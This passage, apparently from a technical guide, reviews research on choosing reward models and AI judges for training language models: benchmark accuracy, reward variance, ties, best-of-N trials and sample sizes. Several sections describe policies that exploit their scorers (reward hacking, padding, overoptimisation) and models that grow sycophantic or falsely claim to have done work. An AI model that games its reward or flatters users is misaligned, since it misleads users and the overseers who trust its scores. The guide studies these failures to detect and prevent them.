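| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Score from another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Score from another reward model | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-N | Seven tests, mostly of skill | 0.87 |
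| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine tests, mostly of skill | 0.72 for all; −0.26 for the nine decent, matched ones |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | PPO | Maths, programming and safety tests | 0.55 for RM-Bench; 0.21 for RewardBench |
| Lai and colleagues | Apparently 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight tests, mostly of skill | 0.22 to 0.38 for verdicts; 0.92 to 0.96 for verdicts with reasons |

The correlations in the last column are not directly comparable because the studies differ in the range of reward models, the benchmark and the outcome measured. Comparisons within a study are safest. Both teams that tried best-of-N and reinforcement learning with the same reward models found that accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N better than those of reinforcement learning.

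The policies were also small, with between 8 and 13 billion parameters. These results may not apply to the leading models of 2026, because larger policies may be better at finding a reward model's flaws or may gain less from a better reward model.

### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal collapse

When a policy trains hard against an imperfect reward model, its score can keep rising while its real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The standard account is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They treated a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

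For best-of-N, they found that a simple curve fitted the gain in true score:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected responses have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about ln N − (N − 1)/N. The constant α describes how useful the reward model is at first, and β describes how quickly its flaws reduce that usefulness as d grows. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β).

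Suppose two reward models both have an α of 1, but β is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With four samples, d is about 0.8 and the gains are 0.67 and 0.61, which a developer could easily mistake for equal. With 1,400 samples, d is about 2.5. The first model's gain peaks there at 1.25, while the second's peaked at about 43 samples and has fallen to 0.63. A test on ordinary responses mainly shows how a reward model behaves at small d, but PPO can make d much larger.

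Wen and colleagues modelled a reward model's errors as random noise. They assumed that its score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise both follow bell curves. Accuracy then determines what share of a response's advantage in score is real. That share is about 10% at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. With a 75% accurate reward model, for example, responses that score 2 points above average are truly better by 1 point on average. Under these assumptions, harder optimisation produces real gains that are smaller than the gains in score, but it never makes the policy worse, and two equally accurate reward models lose the same share.

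Their experiments didn't always follow this pattern. The true score hardly fell as optimisation increased when the standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for almost every copy when the standard was a reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped. This difference appeared even between combinations with similar accuracy, so random noise alone can't explain it.

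A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still train a bad model if it gives high scores to a rare error. Suppose 1 response in 100 falsely claims to have checked its facts, and the reward model scores every such response above all others. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. But best-of-N sampling selects one of these responses whenever the samples include one, which happens 15% of the time with 16 samples, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because each high score makes the policy more likely to repeat the claim. Another reward model could lose the same 2 points of accuracy by misranking responses of nearly equal quality, which would do almost no harm.

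Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues give a mathematical basis for this example in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They study regret, the gap between the true reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned, and prove that a low enough average error on the test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret, because the error can be concentrated in responses that are rare in the test data but common after training. They also show that penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point does not remove the problem in general.

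The theorem covers only the worst case and doesn't show how often it occurs, so a developer can't use it to conclude that a particular reward model is bad. It does rule out a universal accuracy threshold, because the accuracy needed depends on how well the test data cover the responses that the policy will eventually produce.

Higher accuracy may be a disadvantage in some settings. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Yanjun Chen, Dawei Zhu and colleagues used reward models of varying accuracy to train small language models to answer questions. Moderately accurate reward models often produced better policies than the most accurate ones. Reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over a policy's likely responses, may explain this result. Accuracy doesn't capture that spread because it depends only on the order of the scores. The experiment used older and much smaller models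 than the other studies here, so it is weak evidence that developers should ever prefer a less accurate reward model.

### Necessary, but for what?

Malik and colleagues' matched runs support their view that accuracy is necessary, though not sufficient, for good training. The reward model that scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 reduced the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0, and the one that scored 22.1, slightly worse than guessing, left it almost unchanged. The one that scored 41.4 raised it slightly, and every matched reward model that scored 49.8 or higher raised it by at least 5 points.

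For a developer planning to use PPO, this evidence supports using a benchmark to filter out reward models with very low scores. A lead of a few points is a weak basis for choosing among the rest, and matching the policy's lineage and training prompts is likely to matter more. The benefit of a higher score flattened out at around 50, but that figure comes from one policy and one set of tests, so it isn't a reliable pass mark for a different policy. For best-of-N, the benchmark's ranking of reward models is more informative, especially when the benchmark and the intended task use similar prompts.

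The studies mainly measured whether training makes a policy more capable or more popular, so this argument is about those outcomes. Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring alignment. Their outcomes included ToxiGen, which tests for hateful text, and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones, but they combined these results with maths and programming results in a single correlation.

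Users can prefer a less aligned model, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed. If voters like flattery, a benchmark built on their votes can correctly predict the trained model's popularity even though the model has become less honest. Frick and colleagues checked for a milder version of this problem by adjusting the Arena scores for length and formatting. The scores' correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlations with the checkable tests did not change. The adjustment covers only style, so this check can't detect flattery, false confidence or a willingness to help with something harmful.

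## Testing a reward model or judge on the outputs of the model to be trained

Public benchmarks test a reward model or AI judge on prompts and responses that someone else chose. During training, it scores on-policy responses, which the model being trained (the policy) writes to the developer's prompts. It may rank these less accurately than the benchmark's responses, or score them so similarly that the policy learns little. A developer can check for both problems before training by sampling responses from the policy and scoring them.

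### Sampling, scoring and labelling

The test has five steps:

1. Draw several hundred prompts from the training set and have the policy write several responses to each, with the temperature and length limit that training will use.
2. Score every response with each candidate reward model or judge. To put the candidates on one scale, subtract each candidate's average score from its scores and divide by the standard deviation of all its scores.
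3. Calculate the variance of the scores for each prompt and average it over the prompts. The result is the reward variance.
4. Count the prompts on which every response got the same score.
5. Pick two responses to each prompt at random, obtain a trusted label for which is better, and calculate each candidate's accuracy on these pairs.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured reward variance and accuracy in a similar way, using 500 prompts with 10 responses each.

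Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one prompt at 2, 3, 3 and 4, and scores all four responses to a second prompt at −1. The variance is 0.5 for the first prompt and 0 for the second, for an average of 0.25. The variance of all eight scores together is 4.25, so the reward variance on the common scale is 0.25/4.25, or about 0.06. This means about 6% of the variation in scores is between responses to the same prompt. The other 94% comes from the reward model scoring one prompt's responses higher than the other's, which doesn't help the policy choose between responses to either prompt.

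The labels in step 5 are usually the expensive part, but one set is enough for every candidate because they all score the same responses. With 500 pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 4 points. An answer checker can supply the labels for maths or programming, as long as one response in each pair is right and the other wrong. Open-ended tasks need experts or well-tested raters, who will probably disagree often because two responses from one policy tend to be close in quality. Wen and colleagues found that on-policy test responses did not reliably predict training results better than RewardBench's did, so this accuracy should supplement a benchmark score and not replace it.

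A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on which model wrote the responses it grades. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small judge to decide whether answers to science questions met given criteria. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.835 on reference answers and responses from one language model. When the researchers added responses from two other models, its score fell to 0.741. Half of the larger set was the original responses, so the judge probably scored below 0.741 on the new ones.

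### Why a correct ranking can teach slowly

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of three answers, A, B and C, where A is the best and C is the worst. A precise judge scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the right order. A cruder judge scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. It reverses B and C, so it ranks only two of the three pairs correctly.

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, are built on the following update for each prompt:

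update = average over responses of (score − average score) × (direction that makes the response more probable)

The precise judge multiplies the three directions by 0.01, 0 and −0.01, while the cruder judge multiplies them by 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, one update with step size 1 raises the probability of A from 33.3% to 33.4% under the precise judge and to 39.1% under the cruder one.

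The reward variance is about 0.00007 for the precise judge and 0.13 for the cruder one. When every likely response scores close to the average, all the multipliers are close to zero, so the gradient almost vanishes. An unlikely response with a very different score barely changes this, because its low probability gives it little weight in the average.

A tiny gradient at the start would matter less if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise quality by a chosen amount:

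training time ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

V is the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the maximum response length and the policy's network. The lower limit doubles if V is eight times smaller and is ten times higher if V is 1,000 times smaller. If every prompt were like the example above, the limit would be about 12 times higher for the precise judge than for the cruder one. The limit applies to both the reward model's own score and true quality.

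The theorem shows that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a few samples. Because of the hidden constant, a developer can't convert a measured variance into hours of training.

A second theorem, for the simplified kind of policy, shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the policy improves arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it improves much faster. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good response and ranks nearly all the other pairs of responses wrongly. Such a reward model is an extreme case, and Razin and colleagues stress that highly accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training.

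If a judge's scores all fell in a narrow range, step 2 of the test would fix the problem by stretching them. It is more serious if a judge separates responses well on some prompts but hardly at all on others, or if its scores vary mostly between prompts. Multiplying all its scores by a constant does not change the relative sizes of these differences, and it amplifies noise in the estimated gradient. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, it also did not change the overall pattern of results.

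### Variance and accuracy in training runs

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true human preference. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an older open language model that they had first trained on example answers. They trained five reward models on response pairs labeled by ArmoRM, using prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The five differed only in the share of prompts for which the policy generated the pairs. For the remaining prompts, the pairs came from UltraFeedback.

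A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but left the scores of different responses to those prompts nearly equal.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
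| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The five trained reward models are in nearly opposite order in the two accuracy columns. A developer who tested them only on UltraFeedback's responses would have chosen the one that was worst at ranking the policy's own responses.

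The researchers trained the policy with each reward model using RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. The true score, measured by the original ArmoRM, rose significantly more slowly in training with the flattened ArmoRM than with less accurate reward models. The table shows how well each property correlated with the rise in the true score early in training, for this experiment and three repeats with a smaller policy.

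| Property of the reward model | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B, different initial training data | Pythia-1B, different true standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.28 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | −0.51 | −0.07 | −0.51 | −0.18 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

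Variance alone predicted the true gain well in the first experiment but much less well in the repeats. Combining it with accuracy worked better in all four experiments, although only slightly in the third. In that experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance was little help in telling them apart.

Each correlation in the first column is calculated from only six reward models, the five trained ones and the flattened ArmoRM. By the method used earlier for PPE, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together almost perfectly (correlation 0.999), so those models can't show which of the two made the difference. Only the flattened model separates them, and the researchers built it to make this point. It gave the policy almost no guidance on half of the prompts,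 so slower progress is unsurprising. Including this model, which is perfectly accurate but improves the policy slowly, also helps to explain why accuracy has negative correlations in the table.

A less contrived example is the unaltered ArmoRM, which had lower reward variance than any of the five trained reward models. Early in training, the policy's true score rose faster with an imperfect reward model than with ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM defined the true score.

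That advantage was temporary. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall, a form of overoptimisation also called reward hacking. For the same true gain, the more accurate reward models typically moved the policy less from its starting point. The measurements in the correlation table were taken very early in training, after the policy had seen about half of the prompts, and even the full runs covered the prompts only three times. The table therefore favours reward models that raise the true score quickly over ones that stay reliable for longer.

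The spread of scores doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method. A developer who plans to use only best-of-N can skip steps 3 and 4, apart from checking for ties for the highest score.

### The best reward model changes with the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent kind of answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes that kind of answer will quickly learn to write it more often, but a policy that almost never does will get the same low score on nearly every answer.

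Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and six small policies, again using a separate reward model to measure true quality. The table shows the gain in true score after one pass over the prompts. The policies marked "Instruct" had already been trained by their developers to follow instructions.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
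| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

No reward model was best for every policy, but RewardBench would have been a fairly good guide here. Its top scorer produced the largest gain for four of the six policies, although its lead on one of the four is within the margin of error. Choosing it for the other two would have lost 13% to 16% of the best available gain. The four reward models' RewardBench scores differ widely, which makes the good ones easier to identify with a benchmark.

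RM-Gemma-2B's results show why a developer shouldn't choose a reward model by its variance alone. It had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the score it gave rose the most in every case. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and it produced the smallest true gain for four of the six policies. When the policy was Llama-3.2-3B, the score from RM-Gemma-2B rose about twice as much as the score from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did, while the true score rose less.

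A wide spread of scores therefore speeds up the learning of whatever behavior the reward model scores highly, good or bad. A reward model that consistently scores flattering responses far above honest ones may look excellent when judged by its reward variance. The pairs labelled in step 5, like the known-answer questions, should therefore include enough examples that would expose this bias.

### When every response in a group ties

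In GRPO and similar methods, if all the responses in a group get the same score, every score's difference from the group average is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Generating and scoring the responses still uses compute.

Ties are most common when a judge gives a simple pass or fail. If each response passes with probability p, all eight responses in a group get the same verdict with probability

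p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

When responses are scored pass or fail, the chance that all eight responses in a group get the same score is less than 1% if half of responses pass, 17% if one in five passes, 43% if nine in ten pass and 66% if one in 20 passes. The chance also depends on group size, so a developer should count ties in groups of the size that training will use.

Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a group consists of the three answers from the earlier example, the precise judge's scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 become about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, and the cruder judge's become 1.4, −0.8 and −0.6. The precise judge's scores then affect the policy about as strongly as the cruder judge's do, and they put the answers in the right order.

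This rescaling helps when small differences in score reflect real differences in quality. It can't help with exact ties, because there is no difference to enlarge, and it doesn't correct a wrong ranking. It can also amplify noise. If three equally good answers score 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 only because the judge's scores fluctuate, training pushes the policy towards the first as strongly as if it were really better.

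When Razin and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GRPO, the best reward model still varied between policies. With Llama-3.2-1B, however, all four reward models gave similar gains, whereas RM-Tulu-V2-8B had been clearly best in the original experiment. Results from one training method may therefore not carry over to another, even for the same policy and reward model.

Reading a sample of the tied groups will often show why they tied. If the responses are nearly identical, the policy has little to learn from that prompt, and a higher sampling temperature may produce more variety. If they clearly differ in quality, the judge is failing to detect the difference and may need a finer scale or better instructions. If they differ but all fail, the prompt may be too hard, or the criteria may be impossible to meet.

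All-fail groups need particular care on safety prompts. If a policy complies with a dangerous request in all eight samples and the judge correctly fails all eight, the identical scores provide no signal for changing the policy's behavior. Dropping the prompt would hide the problem. The developer can instead add examples of good refusals to the policy's earlier training, so that it sometimes refuses and the judge can reward those refusals.

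### Judges used as rewards

Three papers from 2026 study AI judges whose verdicts are used directly as rewards. In all three, the judge checks a response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward is based on the weighted share of criteria the response meets.

Xie and colleagues compared five judges of different sizes. Four were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state and estimate the probability that a response meets a criterion. The fifth was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. They used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO. The policy scored 0.232 on science questions before training.

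| Judge | Macro-F1 on a fixed set of responses | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Accuracy on fixed responses did not predict which judge would train the best policy. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe trained the best one, the least accurate judge trained the second best, and the most accurate judge trained the worst. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave more of the policy's responses scores near the end of the scale, so scores varied less within each group of four responses. If so, measuring reward variance on the policy's responses might have revealed the problem before training.

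The evidence for that explanation is limited. The comparison covers five judges and one starting policy. The researchers refitted the 1.7-billion-parameter probe on about a fifth as many labels before training the policy with it, so it was not exactly the one in the middle column. GPT-4o both labeled the data for the probes and scored the trained policies, so the results mainly show how well each judge trained a policy to meet GPT-4o's standards. In a blind check, people preferred the best trained policy's answer to the starting model's in 72 of 100 cases, but they did not compare policies trained by different judges.

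In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly varied the format of a judge's verdicts. They trained two small policies with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the more capable GPT-OSS-20B, and tested the trained policies on four sets of medical and scientific questions. This gave 16 comparisons for each change of format. They measured each judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models.

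| Format | Judge's accuracy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with the smaller judge, lower in all 4 with GPT-OSS-20B | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of 8 with GPT-OSS-20B |
| Verdict first, then an explanation | Highest of three formats in 5 of 8 settings | Best or joint best in 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one request instead of one at a time | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 |

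The more accurate format was also the better one for the second and third changes, but not for the first. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts but usually trained a better policy. The researchers attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties. However, the accuracy figures for the two formats aren't strictly comparable, because a rating that misses by one point still earns 90% of the credit, while a wrong true-or-false verdict earns none.

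The choice of judge had a more consistent effect than the choice between ratings and true-or-false verdicts. Across those two formats, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than the one trained with the smaller judge in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by very little. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, graded the policies, so it may have given higher scores for habits learned from GPT-OSS-20B.

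The study also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the count of ties. When GPT-OSS-20B judged one policy's medical answers by giving only a verdict, 38.8% of the groups were complete ties, compared with 6.2% when it explained its reasoning first. Yet the policies trained with the two versions scored almost the same, with 0.262 and 0.261 on one medical test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other. In another case, asking the smaller judge about all the criteria at once raised the share of tied groups from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the policy's scores on the two science tests fell from 0.558 to 0.547 and from 0.516 to 0.494. But that format was also less accurate, which may explain part of the fall. The tie figures come from a single run, while the policy scores are averages over several.

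*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces some tied scores to the questions themselves. Broad questions tend to produce vague criteria. When a language model rewrites them to be more specific, it may refer to a guideline or document that doesn't exist. Every response then fails, and training gets no signal. *QUBRIC* instead bases each rewritten question on points from several strong models' answers, then keeps only the questions that the starting policy passes 20% to 50% of the time. Applied to safety prompts, this filter would remove those on which the policy always misbehaves.

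The main runs all used the same judge, Qwen3-235B, so they don't test whether a more accurate judge would have trained a better policy. The choice of training questions did affect scores on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of response quality. The starting policy scored 71.0. Training with rubrics on the original questions lowered this to 68.6, while training on the rewritten and filtered questions raised it to 76.5.

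The researchers also trained the policy with a reward model from the Skywork V2 series, which does well on RewardBench 2. The policy's responses grew so long that they exceeded the test's limits, and its score fell to 25.8. With a penalty on length, it scored 71.4. Testing the reward model only on the starting policy's responses could easily have missed this problem, because the policy began to write such long responses only during training. A developer who has tested a reward model on the starting policy should therefore sample again from a partly trained one and compare the length of the responses as well as the scores.

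## Running a small training trial and deciding whether to use the source

The last check before full training is to use the source on a small scale and examine the resulting responses. The developer starts with best-of-N sampling because it needs no training. If the reward model does well in that test, the next step is to train a copy of the policy for a short time, measure what changed and decide whether to use the source.

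### Best-of-N as a cheap trial

The developer has the starting policy write 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A trusted judge, such as an expert or an answer checker, then compares that response with a fresh one from the same policy, without being told which is which. The developer can also use the same samples to test selection from fewer responses, by drawing sets of two, four or eight from the 16 and finding the one the reward model scored highest in each set.

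The KL divergence from the starting policy describes how far this selection moves the responses. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Earlier papers treated the formula as exact. It is nearly exact when the policy rarely writes the same response twice, but it can give a value that is much too high for short answers. If a policy says "yes" and "no" equally often and the reward model prefers "yes", the true distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

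Beirami and colleagues also show that a response selected from N samples can beat a fresh one in at most N/(N + 1) of comparisons, which is 94% at N = 16. When the reward model's own scores decide the winner, the selected response will usually win almost that often. If the trusted judge prefers it only 55% of the time, most of the apparent improvement is in the reward model's scores and not in the judge's preferences.

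A small trial can expose a reward model that gives high scores to padded, flattering or wrong responses, especially if someone reads the 50 highest-scoring ones. The trial is much less likely to expose flaws that appear only under heavier training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that best-of-N sampling stays close to the starting policy. Even choosing from 1,000 samples moves the policy only about 6 nats. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the one before, and without a penalty for drift the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The researchers also warn against treating equal distances as equal amounts of optimisation, because reinforcement learning moves the policy further for the same gain.

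A small trial can easily miss a rare flaw that the reward model overrates, such as a false claim to have checked the facts. If the flaw occurs in 1 response out of 10,000, a trial with 500 prompts and 16 responses each has a 55% chance of producing at least one case, and one case in 500 selected responses would barely change the average. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when a policy will start exploiting its scorer, found that the starting policy's rate of exploitation does not determine when exploitation rises sharply. Even if a policy rarely exploits the scorer at first, the behavior may emerge during training and then increase quickly.

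### The highest-scoring robot movements

Selecting by score can also put bad examples into training data. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated robots in *Trusting Imagined Futures*. For each starting situation, they took one short movement from the existing training data and four new ones from the robot's policy. A video model predicted what each movement would look like, and a reward model scored the predicted videos. They also ran every movement in the simulator, so they could compare the scores with what actually happened.

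A new movement got the highest score in 310 of 384 test situations, but in 219 of those 310 (71%) it was worse than the existing one. Replacing the existing movement every time still raised average quality from 0.444 to 0.460 on a 0-to-1 scale, because the improvements were larger than the losses.

The researchers then trained an auditor, a second model that estimates the risk that a high score is an overestimate. A new movement now replaced the existing one only if its score was clearly higher and the auditor's risk estimate was acceptable. This cut the number of replacements to 111, of which 59 (53%) were worse. Average quality stayed at 0.460.

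| Training examples | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|
| Existing movements only | 73.25% |
| Highest score | 74.23% |
| Highest score, if clearly higher | 74.78% |
| Highest score, if clearly higher and the auditor accepts it | 76.25% |

Choosing by score alone and choosing with the auditor gave the same average quality in the test situations, so a developer who looked only at that average would have expected the trained policies to perform equally well. Instead, the audited policy did 2 points better. This advantage is modest, but it held in all three repeats of the training. On one of the four groups of tasks, the audited policy did 1 point worse than the policy trained on existing movements.

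Kong and colleagues also tried the auditor on recordings of a real robot, without retraining a policy. It raised the number of selected movements that completed the task from 45 to 47 out of 60. The number that did so without a collision or similar fault rose from 35 to 42. Recording only task completion would have missed most of the benefit.

### Designing the short run

The best policy for the trial is the one the developer plans to train. If that is too expensive, the next best choice is a smaller model from the same lineage, because Malik and colleagues got poor PPO results with mismatched reward models.

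Evidence on the effect of policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true score at almost the same distance from the starting policy, which suggests that a small policy can show where overoptimisation begins. But they compared only two sizes and noted that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. A small trial policy may therefore pad its answers more than a larger one would, and miss tricks that only a more capable model can find.

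Small models can also be harder to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) trained language models from scratch with randomly chosen settings. Only 8% of the settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Their work covers pretraining, and they expect questions about data to need different techniques, so the percentages don't apply directly to feedback sources. Still, a good source can look bad because the learning rate doesn't suit it, so the developer should try several learning rates and drift penalties for each source. Malik and colleagues reran their mismatched models with a weaker penalty before concluding that the mismatch was the problem.

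A copy of the policy trained with DPO on the source's labels is a useful control. If that copy improves but the one trained with the reward model does not, the labels are probably sound and the problem is in the reward model or the training settings.

How long the run should last depends on whether early results predict later ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a staged approach from researchers at Meta and several universities. They screened training methods with runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, extended the stable ones to 16,000, and then trained one model for 100,000. To predict the later part of a run, they fitted this curve to the earlier part:

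R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C the compute used so far, C_mid the compute needed to reach half of the gain, and B the steepness. Suppose two sources both start at 0.30 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and needs one unit of compute to reach half of its gain. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 but needs three units. After one unit, the first source has the higher pass rate, 0.40 compared with 0.375. After ten units, the second is higher, 0.53 compared with 0.48.

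Reversals like this occurred in the experiments, where small batches of prompts looked better early on but lost to larger ones as training continued. When training was stable, the fitted curves predicted the longer runs well, including the second half of the 100,000-hour run. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used small runs, on models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to predict how best to allocate a larger training budget for a 14-billion-parameter model. The predicted allocation reached a success rate of about 51%, compared with 47% for a rule borrowed from pretraining and 43% for a naive allocation.

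Both studies used tasks such as maths and programming. Scores from a learned reward model are riskier to extrapolate, because true quality can peak and then fall, while the curve above can only rise towards its ceiling. The developer should therefore plot an independent measure of quality beside the reward, and shouldn't assume that quality will keep rising because the reward does. Even on maths problems with checkable answers, Khatri and colleagues saw small-batch runs stop improving on outside tests while scores on held-out training problems kept rising.

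Six to eight evenly spaced checkpoints are enough to show a peak. The developer should decide in advance which checkpoint's result will count, because picking the best one afterwards makes the source look better than it is. If eight checkpoints are equally good and the developer tests each with 780 comparisons, the highest measured win rate will be about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

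Each source also needs at least three runs with different random seeds. *SimHack* found that repeated runs of one recipe began exploiting the scorer at different times, so it predicts a range of starting points rather than a single step. Even with three runs, a trial can miss a serious problem. If a source causes a third of runs to collapse, there is about a 30% chance that all three trial runs will look healthy.

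### How many comparisons the trial needs

Whoever judges the trained policy must be independent of the source. If an AI judge supplied the rewards, neither that judge nor a close relative should decide whether training worked. The usual outcome is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. To distinguish a true win rate of p from 50%, with 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about

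n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.55 this is (0.980 + 0.418)²/0.0025, or about 780 comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

These figures exclude ties and assume a different prompt for each comparison. If a fifth of the comparisons end in ties, about 980 are needed instead of 780.

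To choose between two sources, the developer should compare the two trained policies directly. If one beats the starting policy 60% of the time and the other 55%, telling those rates apart takes about 1,530 comparisons for each policy, or 3,060 in total. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better policy would beat the other about 55% of the time, and detecting that takes about 780 direct comparisons.

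More comparisons don't reduce the differences between seeds. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, that variation gives an average over three seeds a standard error of 1.7 points. Sampling error from 780 comparisons is another 1.8 points, and the combined standard error is 2.5. Ten times as many comparisons would lower it only to about 1.8.

### Testing for flattery, falsehood and unsafe help

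People can prefer a less aligned policy, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The trial should therefore test the policy's alignment separately from their preferences, both before and after training.

| Outcome | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Ask each factual question twice, once with the user stating a false belief | Answers that are right without the belief and wrong with it |
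| False claims | Questions with known answers, and tasks where a log shows what the model really did | False statements, including claims of work not done; count "I don't know" separately |
| Unsafe compliance | Dangerous requests mixed with harmless ones that sound alarming | Dangerous requests that get usable help, and harmless ones that get a refusal |
| Exploiting the scorer | Have a trusted judge rescore the responses with the highest rewards | The gap between the two scores, and responses that use a shortcut |

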